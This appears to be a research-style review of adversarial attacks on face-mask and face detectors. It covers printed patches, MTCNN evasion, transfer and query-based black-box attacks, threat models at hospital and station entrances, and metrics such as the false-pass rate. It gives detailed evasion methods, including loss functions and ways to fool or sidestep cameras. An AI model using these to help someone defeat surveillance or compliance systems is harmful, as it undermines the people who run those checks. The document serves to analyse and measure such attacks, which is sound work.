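A one-step detector can fail on a mask printed with a face by labelling the face as bare or by missing the face and returning nothing. Zhu and colleagues' detection rates count only the masks that the detector found, so they don't separate these two failures. But the attack's objective pushes the detector towards "not masked", and if ordinary masks rarely stop a face detector from finding a face, a mask with a printed nose and mouth shouldn't either. Most of the failures are therefore probably bare-face labels.

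### A false alarm at the hospital door

When a mask check misses a mask printed with a face, it raises a false alarm by classifying the wearer as unmasked. This error helps someone hiding from face recognition, but not someone trying to get in without a mask.

If a gate that opens only for masked faces used a checker that performed as Zhu and colleagues' detector did on the edited pictures, it would refuse about 72 of 100 visitors in ordinary masks printed with a face, compared with 9 of 100 in plain masks. This assumes that the gate treats every undetected mask as a bare face. Many of the visitors refused in printed masks might have bought them because they looked friendlier, and would not know why they were refused.

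## Do printed patches work in front of a real camera?

In the print test of faced masks, the researchers photographed the prints and pasted them back into pictures, so no camera filmed anyone wearing one. Other researchers have attacked face detectors or face recognition with optimised patterns worn by people, sometimes very successfully, but nobody appears to have published a test of a worn patch against a mask-compliance classifier.

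Few patch studies include tests in which someone wears the patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that many earlier studies tested their patches mainly in edited pictures, and that real-world tests are usually limited and qualitative.

### From the file to the camera

A pattern changes at every step between the attacker's computer and the detector. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and cloth takes ink differently from paper. A mask curves around the face and may crease. The pattern fills fewer camera pixels when the wearer is farther away, looks squashed when seen at an angle, and changes in brightness and colour with the light. The camera then adds noise, and compression discards fine detail.

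An attacker can prepare for some of this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch over many random conditions. *AdvScene* (2026) lists rotation, scaling, shifting, perspective and brightness as common choices. Attackers often add two penalties to the loss. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. A non-printability score penalises colours the printer can't produce.

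For patterned clothes, attackers also simulate stretching with thin plate splines, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes. The software moves a few control points, and the rest of the picture bends smoothly with them. This method simulates gentle stretching better than it simulates sharp creases that hide part of the pattern.

Compression rounds numbers, and a rounded number usually stays the same when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

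| What changes | How the attacker can prepare | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printer colours | Penalise unprintable colours, or use only black and white | Ink looks different on different materials |
| Folds in cloth | Warp the pattern at random during optimisation | Sharp creases, or a mask that slips |
| Distance | Vary the size of the pattern | Too few pixels to show the pattern at all |
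| Angle | Vary rotation and perspective | Part of the pattern turns out of view |
| Light | Vary brightness and contrast | Overexposure and coloured light |
| Blur and compression | Favour smooth patterns, add noise | Unknown camera settings |

A printed patch can't adapt to the scene. As *AdvScene* points out, a finished patch therefore still has to be tested from many positions, even if it is better optimised.

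### Hiding a face from MTCNN

In 2019, Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues tested printed patches in front of a real camera for *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*. MTCNN is a popular face detector made of three small networks. It first makes shrunken copies of the camera picture, each 0.709 times as wide as the last. The first network, P-Net, slides a 12-by-12-pixel window over each copy and passes on anything that might be a face. The second network narrows down these candidates, and the third locates the facial landmarks.

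A face 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 13 pixels after six steps, so it roughly fills P-Net's window. A patch one third as wide as the face is then only about four pixels wide. This shrinking makes MTCNN resistant to small marks on a face, but it should also mean that a patch that fools P-Net has little fine detail to lose to blur.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only P-Net, because FGSM and similar methods are hard to apply to all three networks together. If P-Net passes nothing on, the other two have nothing to examine. The patch minimises

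L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + α · L_TV + β · L_BLK.

L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how strongly P-Net reports a face at three picture sizes, chosen around the size that contributes most to the detection. The other two terms depend only on the patch, whose pixel values p run from 0 for black to 1 for white:

L_TV = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ), and L_BLK = Σ (1 − pᵢ,ⱼ).

L_TV is the total variation. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its two neighbours have 0.8 and 1.0, the differences are 0.6 and 0.8, and the pixel adds √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0 to L_TV. The same pixel adds 0.8 to L_BLK, an optional penalty on black that makes the patch look less odd on a surgical mask. A plain white patch would score zero on both terms but would probably not hide a face. The researchers set the weights α and β, which balance these aims, by trial and error.

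To prepare the patches, the researchers photographed a face with a printed grid on it, in different head positions and slightly different light. The grid showed how a flat rectangle became a tilted four-sided shape in each photograph, so the software could insert every new version of the patch correctly. After 2,000 rounds of optimisation, they printed the patches on an ordinary black-and-white printer. They then filmed two set-ups, one with patches on a surgical mask and one with a patch on each cheek, at close, middle and long range.

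The paper shows the miss rates only in a chart, averaged over 1,000 frames for each setting of MTCNN's shrinking step. It describes the rates as significantly higher with the patches in both set-ups but gives no percentages. The attack was white-box, and the patches did not transfer well to people who were not in the training photographs, so an attacker would need to know the detector's internals and make a new patch for each wearer.

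### When the mask check never runs

In a two-stage system, the mask classifier runs only on faces that the detector has found, so an attacker who can hide a face doesn't need to know anything about the classifier or its training data. *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (2021) makes the same point about software that locates the eyes, nose and mouth, which can't run either if the MTCNN attack hides the face.

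Someone with patches on a surgical mask is already wearing a mask, so if the detector misses their face, that mainly helps them hide from face recognition. The cheek patches leave the nose and mouth bare, so they could let someone break a mask rule without setting off an alert, but they wouldn't open a gate that has to detect a mask first.

### Patches for unknown detectors

Companies rarely publish their face detectors, so an outsider usually can't compute the gradients that the MTCNN attack needs. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised patches on three public detectors (MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes) and tested them on systems whose inner workings they did not know.

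Their method uses attention heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that contribute most to a detector's face score. To make each map, the software takes the grids of numbers produced by a convolutional layer, weights each grid by how strongly the face score depends on it, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. It then pools the maps from the three detectors. On an ordinary picture, the pooled map peaks strongly over the face.

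The patches are meant to flatten that peak. For N photographs with pooled maps H₁ to H_N, Ma and colleagues minimise

L = (1/N) Σ ‖ Clip( Hᵢ − mean(Hᵢ) ) ‖ + γ · L_TV.

"Clip" limits the values to between 0 and 1, and the double bars measure the overall size of the result. For example, a map with four regions valued at 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.3. Subtracting the mean and clipping leaves 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, which has a size of 0.6. A map with 0.3 everywhere would score zero. The method still uses gradients, but only those of the public detectors.

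Each participant needed eight photographs with checkerboard squares on the cheeks, which together covered distances of 30, 60 and 90 centimetres, three angles, and bright and dim light. The optimisation took about 15 minutes. The patches were laser-printed in black and white and measured 5 by 6 centimetres.

Seventeen people took part in the experiments. For the commercial devices, the paper gives example pictures and calls the results consistent, but does not report a success rate for each device.

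| System | Result with the optimised patches | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Light-DSFD and Yoloface, two research detectors | Faces missed | 97.5% at 60 cm |
| Camera apps on four phones (iPhone, Samsung, Xiaomi, Vivo) | Faces missed | Not given |
| Windows 10 camera app on a laptop | Faces missed | Not given |
| B612, a photo app | Face missed, so no beauty filter | Not given |
| Alipay face payment | "No face detected" | Not given |
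| Surveillance camera with a temperature sensor | Face missed, so no temperature reading | Not given |
| Face unlocking on the Samsung, Xiaomi and Vivo phones | Attack worked | Not given |
| Face unlocking on the iPhone | Attack failed | No successes |

The surveillance camera is the closest of these to a mask check at an entrance. Its temperature sensor stopped working whenever the detector found no face, and a mask classifier that relied on the same detector would presumably not run either. The iPhone resisted the attack because its unlocking system projects infrared dots to measure the face's three-dimensional shape, which a flat print barely changes.

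Ten kinds of random patches failed to hide faces, so covering the cheeks was not enough by itself. At 60 centimetres, making the patches with a second public detector as well as MTCNN improved the success rate by 40%, and adding a third improved it by another 12%. Patches made with MTCNN alone would have worked in about 46% of pictures if these are percentage points, or about 62% if they are relative gains.

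Ma and colleagues also counted the frames in four videos, all run through the same face detector.

| Video | Frames | Frames with a face found | Frames with the face missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 | 98.3% |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 | 94.6% |
| No patches, all three distances | 647 | 647 | 0% |

These rates are impressive, but the patches worked less well at a distance. The detector found the face about ten times as often at 90 centimetres as at 30, and a camera above a door may be several metres away. In a separate test in good light, all six newer detectors gave patched faces higher confidence scores at 90 centimetres than at 60, probably because the patches were less distinct. A few detected frames may also be enough to defeat the attack, since a mask check could run on any one of the 19 frames in the third video.

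Smaller patches were much less effective, and patches near the eyes worked better than those near the mouth, which makes an effective pattern harder to hide on a mask. Colour patches did worse than black-and-white ones because light and camera hardware alter their colours. The researchers still made a version that looked like decoration on a medical mask, and the disguise reduced its success against Yoloface only slightly.

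This is the strongest evidence that an outsider could hide a face, because it covers a wide range of devices. The result still needs to be replicated with success rates for each device, especially since *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge for worn attacks on face recognition.

### A fabric mask in a corridor

*Adversarial Mask*, released by Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues in 2021 and revised in 2022, tested whether a pattern still works on cloth, which flat patches on the cheeks don't show. The attack tries to stop a face recognition system from matching the wearer to a stored identity, not to stop a detector from noticing the mask.

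They optimised a single pattern on 500 pictures of 100 people, so that it would work for any wearer. The software used a three-dimensional model of each face to wrap the mask around it, and randomly varied the mask's position, rotation, contrast, brightness and noise. The pattern minimises

E[ ( cos( f(x′), e ) + 1 ) / 2 ] + 0.1 · L_TV,

where f(x′) is the list of numbers that the recogniser computes for the masked face, e is the stored list for that person, and E is the average over people and conditions. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a scale from 0 to 1, the same range as L_TV in this attack. Zolfi and colleagues left out thin plate splines because they expected a mask to keep its shape on a face better than a T-shirt does on a body.

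The researchers printed the pattern on a white fabric mask and on paper cut to the same shape. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked down a long corridor towards a network camera seven times, wearing a different face covering or none each time. MTCNN detected the faces for the recogniser to identify.

| Face covering | Detected faces correctly recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
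| Blue surgical mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Optimised pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Optimised pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The system counted a person as identified if it recognised them in at least 7 out of 10 frames. It failed to identify 29 of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask, but no more than five when they wore any of the comparison masks. Random colours did no better than plain blue, so the effect comes from the optimised pattern and not just from a busy design.

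Fabric masks did only about one percentage point worse than paper ones, which Zolfi and colleagues attribute to the printer's difficulty with colours on cloth. An attack can evidently still work when it is printed on cloth and the wearer is walking. The attacker had full access to the recogniser in the live test, but the masks had a similar effect when the researchers ran the recordings through other recognisers.

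The percentages include only frames in which MTCNN found a face, so they don't measure missed faces.

### Turning, dimming and colouring the scene

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, changed one condition at a time to find out when printed patches stop working. They used patches printed on ordinary paper to attack two general object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, in an indoor scene with household objects and a picture of a person. One patch could go anywhere in the scene, and the other had to overlap the object it was meant to hide.

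Without a patch, YOLOv5 detected the pictured person with a confidence of 0.70. An overlapping 7 by 7 centimetre patch facing the camera reduced this to 0.19. The table shows the confidence after the researchers rotated the patch. Rotating it about the x and y axes probably means tipping it backwards and turning it sideways, and rotating it about the z axis probably means spinning it like a wheel.

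| Axis | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| y | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| z | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

When Schack and colleagues turned only the patch, it lost most of its effect at 60 degrees around the y axis. Ma and colleagues found that turned faces were easier to hide, but when a person turns, the face turns along with the patch, and face detectors are weaker on faces seen from the side.

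The patch that could be placed anywhere suppressed far more detections at 30% of the picture's width than at 12%. It also had to be reasonably close to its target.

The results from edited pictures and real ones differed more when the lighting changed. The patch worked at every brightness level set in software. Under a real lamp, it stopped working once the picture was so overexposed that bright areas turned plain white, but dimming the lamp made little difference. The researchers had fixed the camera's exposure to produce this effect. A camera with automatic exposure would compensate to some extent, though perhaps not for a visitor in front of a sunny doorway.

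Coloured light was also hard to simulate. The printed patch failed under real lamp colours from roughly blue to violet, but simulated light disturbed it only slightly, and at different colours. In one comparison, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the simulation. A lower score means a stronger attack, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effect.

That comparison produced the "up to 64%" discrepancy in the paper's summary. The researchers had trained a small network on only 28 pictures to find the software settings that best matched the lamp. Part of the gap may therefore come from poorly matched settings rather than from effects that software can't reproduce. Few entrances have violet lighting, so overexposure and angle seem more relevant to a mask check.

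No later study appears to have repeated this experiment, but other patches have worked better in newer tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patches in 540 frames, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and at angles of up to 90 degrees. The patches could fool an undefended object detector under varied conditions. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches that hid them from pedestrian detectors and kept working through common changes of pose and viewpoint.

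Those worn patches measured 24 by 24 centimetres, about 19 times the area of one cheek patch and too big for a face. To fool the mask classifier itself, a visitor would need a pattern that fits on the face, still lets the face detector find the face, and makes the classifier label a bare nose and mouth "correctly masked" as the visitor walks past.

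## What would an attacker need at a hospital or station entrance?

A visitor who wants to fool a mask check first has to know how the system uses its result. The best-documented real systems counted people rather than opening gates or calling guards, so an individual would have gained almost nothing by fooling them.

### Counting, alerting and opening doors

In May 2020 RATP, the Paris metro authority, began testing mask-detection software from the French company Datakalab at Châtelet station. According to Leloup (2020), a *Le Monde* article copied in the forum thread *RATP*, the test was to start with six cameras and grow to twelve. Each camera analysed images in its own working memory and sent out only statistics. Bloomberg News' *Paris Tests Face-Mask Recognition Software on Metro Riders* (2020) reports that staff would see the share of masked riders on a dashboard after a 15-minute delay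 and RATP ruled out fines.

RATP planned a three-month test, but it may have ended early. In June 2020 CNIL, the French data protection authority, warned that smart cameras need a specific legal basis wherever people can't in practice object to the analysis. Genzwurker-Kastner (2021), in *Transports publics*, writes that the use of such cameras then stopped.

A French decree of 10 March 2021 gave public transport operators a legal basis for measuring mask wearing with their existing cameras. Service-Public.fr's *In transportation, respecting the wearing of masks measured by intelligent video* sets out the limits. Operators could use only fixed cameras and could not store or share the images. The output was the number of people detected and the percentage wearing masks, updated at most once every 20 minutes. Maxwell (2021) describes software that detects heads and classifies each as masked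 or unmasked, without identifying anyone.

The ministry had told the regulator that operators would not use the results to send enforcement staff straight to a station, according to CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020 portant avis* (2020). If the percentage was low, operators would make general announcements and perhaps send information staff. The permission was due to expire after one year, in March 2022.

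In Bangkok, AiMASK analysed one-hour recordings from city cameras and counted 1,124,524 people over 90 days in early 2021, according to *Investigating public behavior with artificial intelligence-assisted detection of face mask wearing*.

Much of the evidence on mask-checking gates and alerts comes from companies that sell them. Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker, describes an entrance screen that turns green if the visitor has a normal temperature and is wearing a mask. ACTi's *Missing Mask Detection* advertises software that alerts security staff when somebody enters or stays in a monitored area without a mask. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence for pandemic preparedness and response* found examples of live monitoring of compliance with health rules only in grey literature (material published outside academic journals). Sales pages show which systems were on offer, but they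 are poor evidence of how many entrances those systems controlled.

It is also unclear how many mask checks still run in 2026. In France, CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) states that smart cameras in public spaces are in principle illegal without a dedicated legal framework, unless their purpose is purely statistical. That seems to allow counting masks, but not sending alerts about individual passengers.

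Hospitals have a longer-lasting reason to check masks. *Real-Time Monitoring of Personal Protective Equipment Adherence Using On-Device Artificial Intelligence Models* (Horesh, Oz Rokach and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for staff masks, gloves and gowns that runs on a Raspberry Pi 5. The monitor recognised single items with 93% to 97% accuracy, but all 7,142 images in its dataset show the same 11 people, so it is still a prototype.

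### What one wrong answer is worth

| Use of the answer | Example | Gain from a false pass | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a gate | Hikvision's entrance screen | The visitor gets in, if the temperature is also normal | The visitor has to wait or find a guard |
| Alerting staff | ACTi's software | Nobody comes | A guard comes for no reason |
| Counting live | Paris metro, French decree | A percentage rises very slightly | A percentage falls very slightly |
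| Counting from recordings | AiMASK in Bangkok | The same, after the visitor has left | The same, unless a person corrects it |

AiMASK counted 12,494 people on an average day. One unmasked person who fooled it would have lowered the measured share of unprotected people by 0.008 percentage points. Lowering that share from 4% to 3% for a day would have taken about 125 people with working attacks.

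The system's ordinary errors were much larger than that. In a test on 3,000 people, AiMASK accepted 87 of the 1,435 whom human graders considered unprotected (6%) and flagged 174 of the 1,565 whom they considered protected (11%). At that second rate, it would report about 11% of people as unprotected even if everyone in Bangkok wore a mask properly, yet the published share was only 4.02%. The test pictures may have been unusually hard, or staff may have removed many false alarms when they sorted the flagged people by hand into "no mask" and "incorrect mask". Nobody rechecked the people AiMASK accepted, so false passes went uncorrected.

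A transport operator probably has more to gain from fooling a mask counter than passengers do, since it might want its stations to look more compliant than they are. But an operator can alter the published percentage without attacking the detector.

### Five places to change the input

Between the visitor's face and the classifier, an attacker could interfere at five points.

| Point | Possible change | Access needed | Easier use of the same access |
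|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A patch, a printed mask, an odd way of wearing a mask | Being there | Wear a normal mask for a few seconds |
| The scene | A lamp, a poster or a screen near the entrance | Permission or time to install it | Block the camera's view |
| The camera | A sticker on the lens, new settings, altered software | A ladder or an administrator's password | Turn the camera away |
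| The network | Altered video frames on their way to the classifier | A position on the internal network, and unencrypted video or the keys to it | Replay old video of masked visitors |
| The stored image | Altered recordings, before a later analysis | An account on the storage system | Delete the recording or edit the result |

FGSM and the other pixel-level attacks belong in the last two rows, or inside the camera's own software. On a live network, the attacker has to intercept and decode each frame, find the face, compute the change, re-encode the frame and pass it on before anybody notices a delay. Recordings are easier to alter because the attacker can spend hours on one file.

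A system's design can remove some of these points. In the Paris test no picture left the camera, so an intruder on the network could have falsified only the statistics. Horesh and colleagues' monitor also needs no external server, so an attacker would have to get into the small computer itself. Bangkok's system received its recordings as files, which somebody with access to the storage could have altered beforehand.

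AiMASK also differs from the usual two-stage design in its first step, which looks for people using OpenPose, software that locates up to 135 points on the body, hands, face and feet. Patches that hide a face from a face detector might therefore fail to hide the wearer from AiMASK, though nobody seems to have tested this.

An attacker who controls the video after capture can often do something simpler than an adversarial attack. If the same account can change the alert settings, the attacker can switch off the check, and if it can reach the door controller, the attacker can open the door. These options seriously weaken the case for FGSM as a practical threat at an entrance, but they don't rule it out. Sometimes an intruder can alter the video but can't control the door. Disabling the check may also set off a fault warning, and replayed video shows the wrong person to a guard watching the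 screen. Faint noise leaves the right person on the screen and the system apparently healthy. This would suit an insider who needs to stay hidden for weeks, though few people are likely to go to that much effort to avoid wearing a mask.

### Copying an attack from a substitute

Few outsiders will have the gradients that a white-box attack needs. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround, in which attackers train a substitute model locally, alter images until they fool it, and send those images to the target. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a model less than it seems to, as a 2020 tutorial from HdM Stuttgart, a German university, also explains.

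In many fields, an attacker has to query the target to learn how it labels the training pictures for a substitute model. A mask check is easier to copy because anyone can see whether a face in a photograph has a mask. An attacker can download a labelled public mask dataset and train a substitute without going near the hospital.

The linear model from the FGSM example gives an idea of how good the copy has to be. Suppose the substitute's gradient has the same sign as the target's for a fraction q of the pixel values, and all the target's weights are equally large. The matching pixels push the target's score the right way and the others push it back, so

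shift with the substitute = (2q − 1) × shift with full access.

If q is 0.5, the substitute is no better than chance and the shift is zero. In the example, an attacker with full access shifted the score by 2.7 at an epsilon of 0.009 and needed a shift of more than 2 to flip the label. At that epsilon, an attacker with a substitute would need the signs to agree for about 87% of the pixel values. At an epsilon of 0.045, five times as large, 57% is enough. An attacker with a poor copy can compensate with a stronger change, but that change is easier to see. Real networks aren't linear, so the percentages are only illustrative.

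In 2023, Ul Haque and colleagues tested a black-box attack on a deep-learning mask detector, using an attacker with only partial information about the model. Accuracy fell from 96.48% to 49.25%. Sheikh and Zafar's white-box attack, with full access to the model, had reduced accuracy to 14.53%. The attack seems to have been much less effective without full access, though the comparison is rough because the two detectors had different initial accuracies and the attacks may have differed in strength.

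The threat implied by the 49.25% figure depends on what the partial information includes. An attacker with the target's own training pictures can build a much closer copy of the detector than one who has only seen the camera above the door. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors were false passes. Attacks designed to produce a chosen label generally transfer to other models less well than attacks designed to cause any error.

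### Why a shared starting network may help

Many mask checkers start from the same few public networks. AiMASK and the monitor from Horesh and colleagues both use MobileNetV3, the successor to the MobileNetV2 in Sheikh and Zafar's study.

If the developer keeps the public layers frozen, as Sheikh and Zafar did, an attacker who does the same with the same network gets a substitute whose lower layers are identical to the target's. Call the output of those layers h(x), a list of numbers computed from the picture x. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

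∇ₓJ = Aᵀ · ∇ₕJ,

where A lists how strongly each number in h responds to each pixel. The attacker knows A exactly, because it depends only on the public weights and the picture. The only unknown is ∇ₕJ, which describes how the target's top layers use those numbers to tell a masked face from a bare one. Any top layers that do this well probably rely on many of the same numbers, so the substitute's version may be a fair guess.

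This argument is weaker if the developer also trained the lower layers, because their weights then differ from the public ones. The attacker would also have to guess which public network the developer started from, but so few are popular that building a substitute from each would be feasible.

Evidence from other image tasks partly supports the argument. Park (2024), in *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack*, assumes that attackers can easily get a good substitute, even one whose structure differs from the target's, because pre-trained models are widely available. But Park also notes that attacks on a substitute don't always transfer. Malik (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration*, reports that substitutes trained on large labelled datasets produce attacks that transfer better, which would favour networks trained on ImageNet. In face recognition, Zhou (2025), in *Improving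 the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, got stronger black-box attacks by starting some of the substitute's weights from pre-trained values and others from random ones, so variety may matter as well as similarity. An experimenter could test whether similarity matters for mask checks by using one MobileNetV2 substitute to attack several checkers, then comparing the results for checkers that share its base with those for checkers that don't.

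### Asking the target

The other black-box route uses the target's own answers. If the system reveals its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time:

gᵢ ≈ ( J(x + s·eᵢ) − J(x) ) / s,

where s is a small step and eᵢ means that only value i changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 150,529 queries. Attackers reduce this by changing many values at random in each query and averaging the results, but they may still need thousands of queries.

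A lamp that turns green or red shows only the label. The attacker can start with two pictures, a bare face that gets "unmasked" and a masked face that gets "correctly masked", and blend them. If the half-and-half blend still gets "correctly masked", the next query uses more of the bare face. Otherwise it uses less. Ten queries are enough to find where the label changes, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then searches along the boundary between the labels for a picture that is closer to the bare face but still gets "correctly masked". Park's method combines both routes, using a substitute to reduce the number of queries.

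These methods suit an online service that accepts uploaded pictures. At a hospital door, each query requires a person to stand in front of the camera. At two seconds each, the 150,529 queries would take three and a half days without a break, and small changes in pose and light would outweigh the effect of changing a single pixel. A system under the French decree would have been even less useful to an attacker, because it produced at most 72 results a day, each a percentage for a whole crowd.

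A more realistic attacker would buy the same product and test it at home. They could make many attempts there without being noticed, using printed designs or pictures on a screen instead of a person in front of the camera. Ma and colleagues have shown that patches optimised on public face detectors can fool commercial devices. But the terminal at home may run a different software version from the one at the hospital, and the lighting will be different.

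### Newer detectors

Mask detectors have continued to improve since the first attack studies. In *YOLO-ISAM*, Fadhil, Shaker and Abdullatif (2025) modified the object detector YOLOv5 to find small masked faces several metres away, and reported accuracies from 91% to 100% on four datasets. These figures come from ordinary pictures, so they are not evidence that the detector resists attack.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words, could check for a mask without any special training. The known attack results on mask checks come from older and much smaller networks, such as MobileNetV2 and the ShuffleNet V1 that Panigrahi and colleagues attacked, so their percentages can't be used to predict whether a vision-language model would be easier or harder to fool. An attack built on a MobileNetV2 substitute might be less likely to transfer to such a model because the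 two have different structures, but this is an untested guess.

### Wearing the mask for ten seconds

Anyone who owns a mask can more easily wear it properly at the door and pull it down afterwards. The classifier correctly detects the mask, so this method needs no knowledge of the model and works against every gate that checks only once. CNIL mentions a similar weakness in the temperature checks that often came with mask detection, since a visitor can take a drug to lower a fever.

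It is hard to say how often people took their masks off after entering a building. *Methods to Evaluate COVID-19 Preventive Hygiene Programs* compared mask wearing at entrances and inside buildings in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In gyms, 42% of people wore a mask over the nose and mouth on entering, and 0% did inside. In large shops the share fell from 11% to 4%, but in banks it rose from 31% to 48%, and at the main entrances of health facilities it hardly changed (13% and 12%). The observers counted people at the door and inside in separate sessions, so the figures don't track individuals, and they cover only a few places of each kind. AiMASK found a slightly smaller share of people unprotected inside Bangkok's markets (2.64%) than at their entrances (3.21%), which also suggests that not everyone takes the mask off after entering.

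In *Prevalence of unmasked and improperly masked behavior in indoor public areas*, observers watched 2,080 visitors in shops in Louisville, Kentucky, in December 2020. On average, 96% wore a mask but only 86% wore one properly, so about one visitor in ten wore a mask badly without using any trick. An entrance check would have to catch those people before adversarial patches were worth worrying about.

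Putting on a mask for ten seconds doesn't work where cameras monitor people continuously, as they do in areas covered by ACTi's software. A patch might be more useful there, but it would have to work for much longer, and at every angle and distance from which a camera sees the wearer. Fooling the camera at a single gate is easier, but a visitor there has less need of a patch because wearing a mask briefly is enough. The patch would mainly appeal to someone who refuses to put on a mask even for a moment, or who wants to prove that the system can be fooled.

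No adversarial attack on a working mask check appears to be on public record. The known cases are experiments by researchers, and the painted mask in Bali fooled human guards. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would be logged as an ordinary compliant visitor, and a system that deletes its pictures at once, as the French decree required, leaves no images to examine later. Still, because anyone can use the ten-second trick, there is little reason to suspect that many such attacks have gone unreported.

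## How should an attack on a mask detector be measured?

There is no public record of an attack on a deployed mask check, so experiments are the only guide to how well such an attack would work. Most report the model's accuracy under attack. That number combines harmless errors with those that would let an unmasked person through, and it depends on how hard the experimenter tried to fool the model.

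### Four rates

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For N pictures, where yᵢ is the right label of picture i and x′ᵢ is its attacked copy,

robust accuracy = (number of pictures with C(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ) / N.

The attack success rate usually covers only the pictures that the model got right beforehand:

attack success rate = (pictures right before the attack and wrong after it) / (pictures right before it).

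If a model is right on 70 of 100 pictures and an attack leaves 35 of those right, the attack's success rate is 50% when measured only on the pictures the model first got right, or 65% when every wrong answer after the attack counts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the model must have been right to begin with, so readers have to check which rate a paper reports.

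Neither rate tells a hospital how many people got in. That takes a third one:

false-pass rate under attack = (faces without a properly worn mask that get the label "correctly masked") / (all faces without a properly worn mask).

Carlini and colleagues give a parallel from malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Suppose a checker correctly labels 100 unmasked people. Attack A makes it label 70 of them "incorrectly masked" and 10 "correctly masked". Attack B, which aims for "correctly masked", makes it give 30 of them that label and 5 the label "incorrectly masked".

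| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Still "unmasked" | 20 | 65 |
| "Incorrectly masked" | 70 | 5 |
| "Correctly masked" | 10 | 30 |
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 65% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 35% |
| False-pass rate | 10% | 30% |

Attack B looks less than half as strong by the usual measures, yet it gets three times as many people past the check.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain that papers proposing a defence normally test untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones. For a mask check, the strongest untargeted attack shows how many faces could get any wrong label, which is an upper limit on false passes, though the actual number may be lower. To measure the actual risk, an experimenter has to use a targeted attack that aims for the label "correctly masked".

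Readers can sometimes recover the false passes from a paper that doesn't count them. Recall for "correctly masked" is the share of properly masked faces that get that label, and precision is the share of faces with that label that deserve it. With M properly masked faces,

false passes = M × recall × (1/precision − 1).

If 350 faces truly belong to the passing label (M = 350), recall is 0.10 and precision is 0.25, the model gives that label to 140 faces, 35 of them correctly. The other 105 are false passes. Sheikh and Zafar computed precision and recall at every epsilon, so their scores for that label would be enough to calculate how many of the model's errors were false passes.

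A face detector needs a fourth measure, the detection rate, which is the number of faces found divided by the number present. The same rate applies to one-step mask detectors, with masks counted instead of faces.

### How large a change does the attack need?

A robust accuracy figure applies to only one epsilon, so testers plot accuracy over a range of epsilons. Masís's hospital exercise, published by Packt, compares the original classifier with a retrained one this way, starting from no attack and using FGSM for speed.

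The shape of the curve also shows whether the attack is working. A larger epsilon allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise as epsilon grows. If it does, the attack has missed changes it was allowed to make. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack fools the model on every picture. At an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same flat grey, and the model must then give them all the same label. On Sheikh and Zafar's test set, that would leave at most 34% right. A curve that flattens well above 34% points to a faulty attack rather than a robust model. Sheikh and Zafar's curve stops at an epsilon of 0.009, with accuracy still falling.

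Another approach is to find the smallest change that flips each picture and take the average, which software libraries call empirical robustness:

average over pictures of ( min ‖x′ − x‖ such that C(x′) ≠ y ).

*DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness by this smallest change and introduces an attack to find it. For a gate, it should be the smallest change that makes C(x′) "correctly masked". Its average over a set of pictures can mislead. If five pictures need changes of 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.042, the average is 0.010, but an epsilon of 0.003 fools the model on four of them. The median, 0.002, describes this model better.

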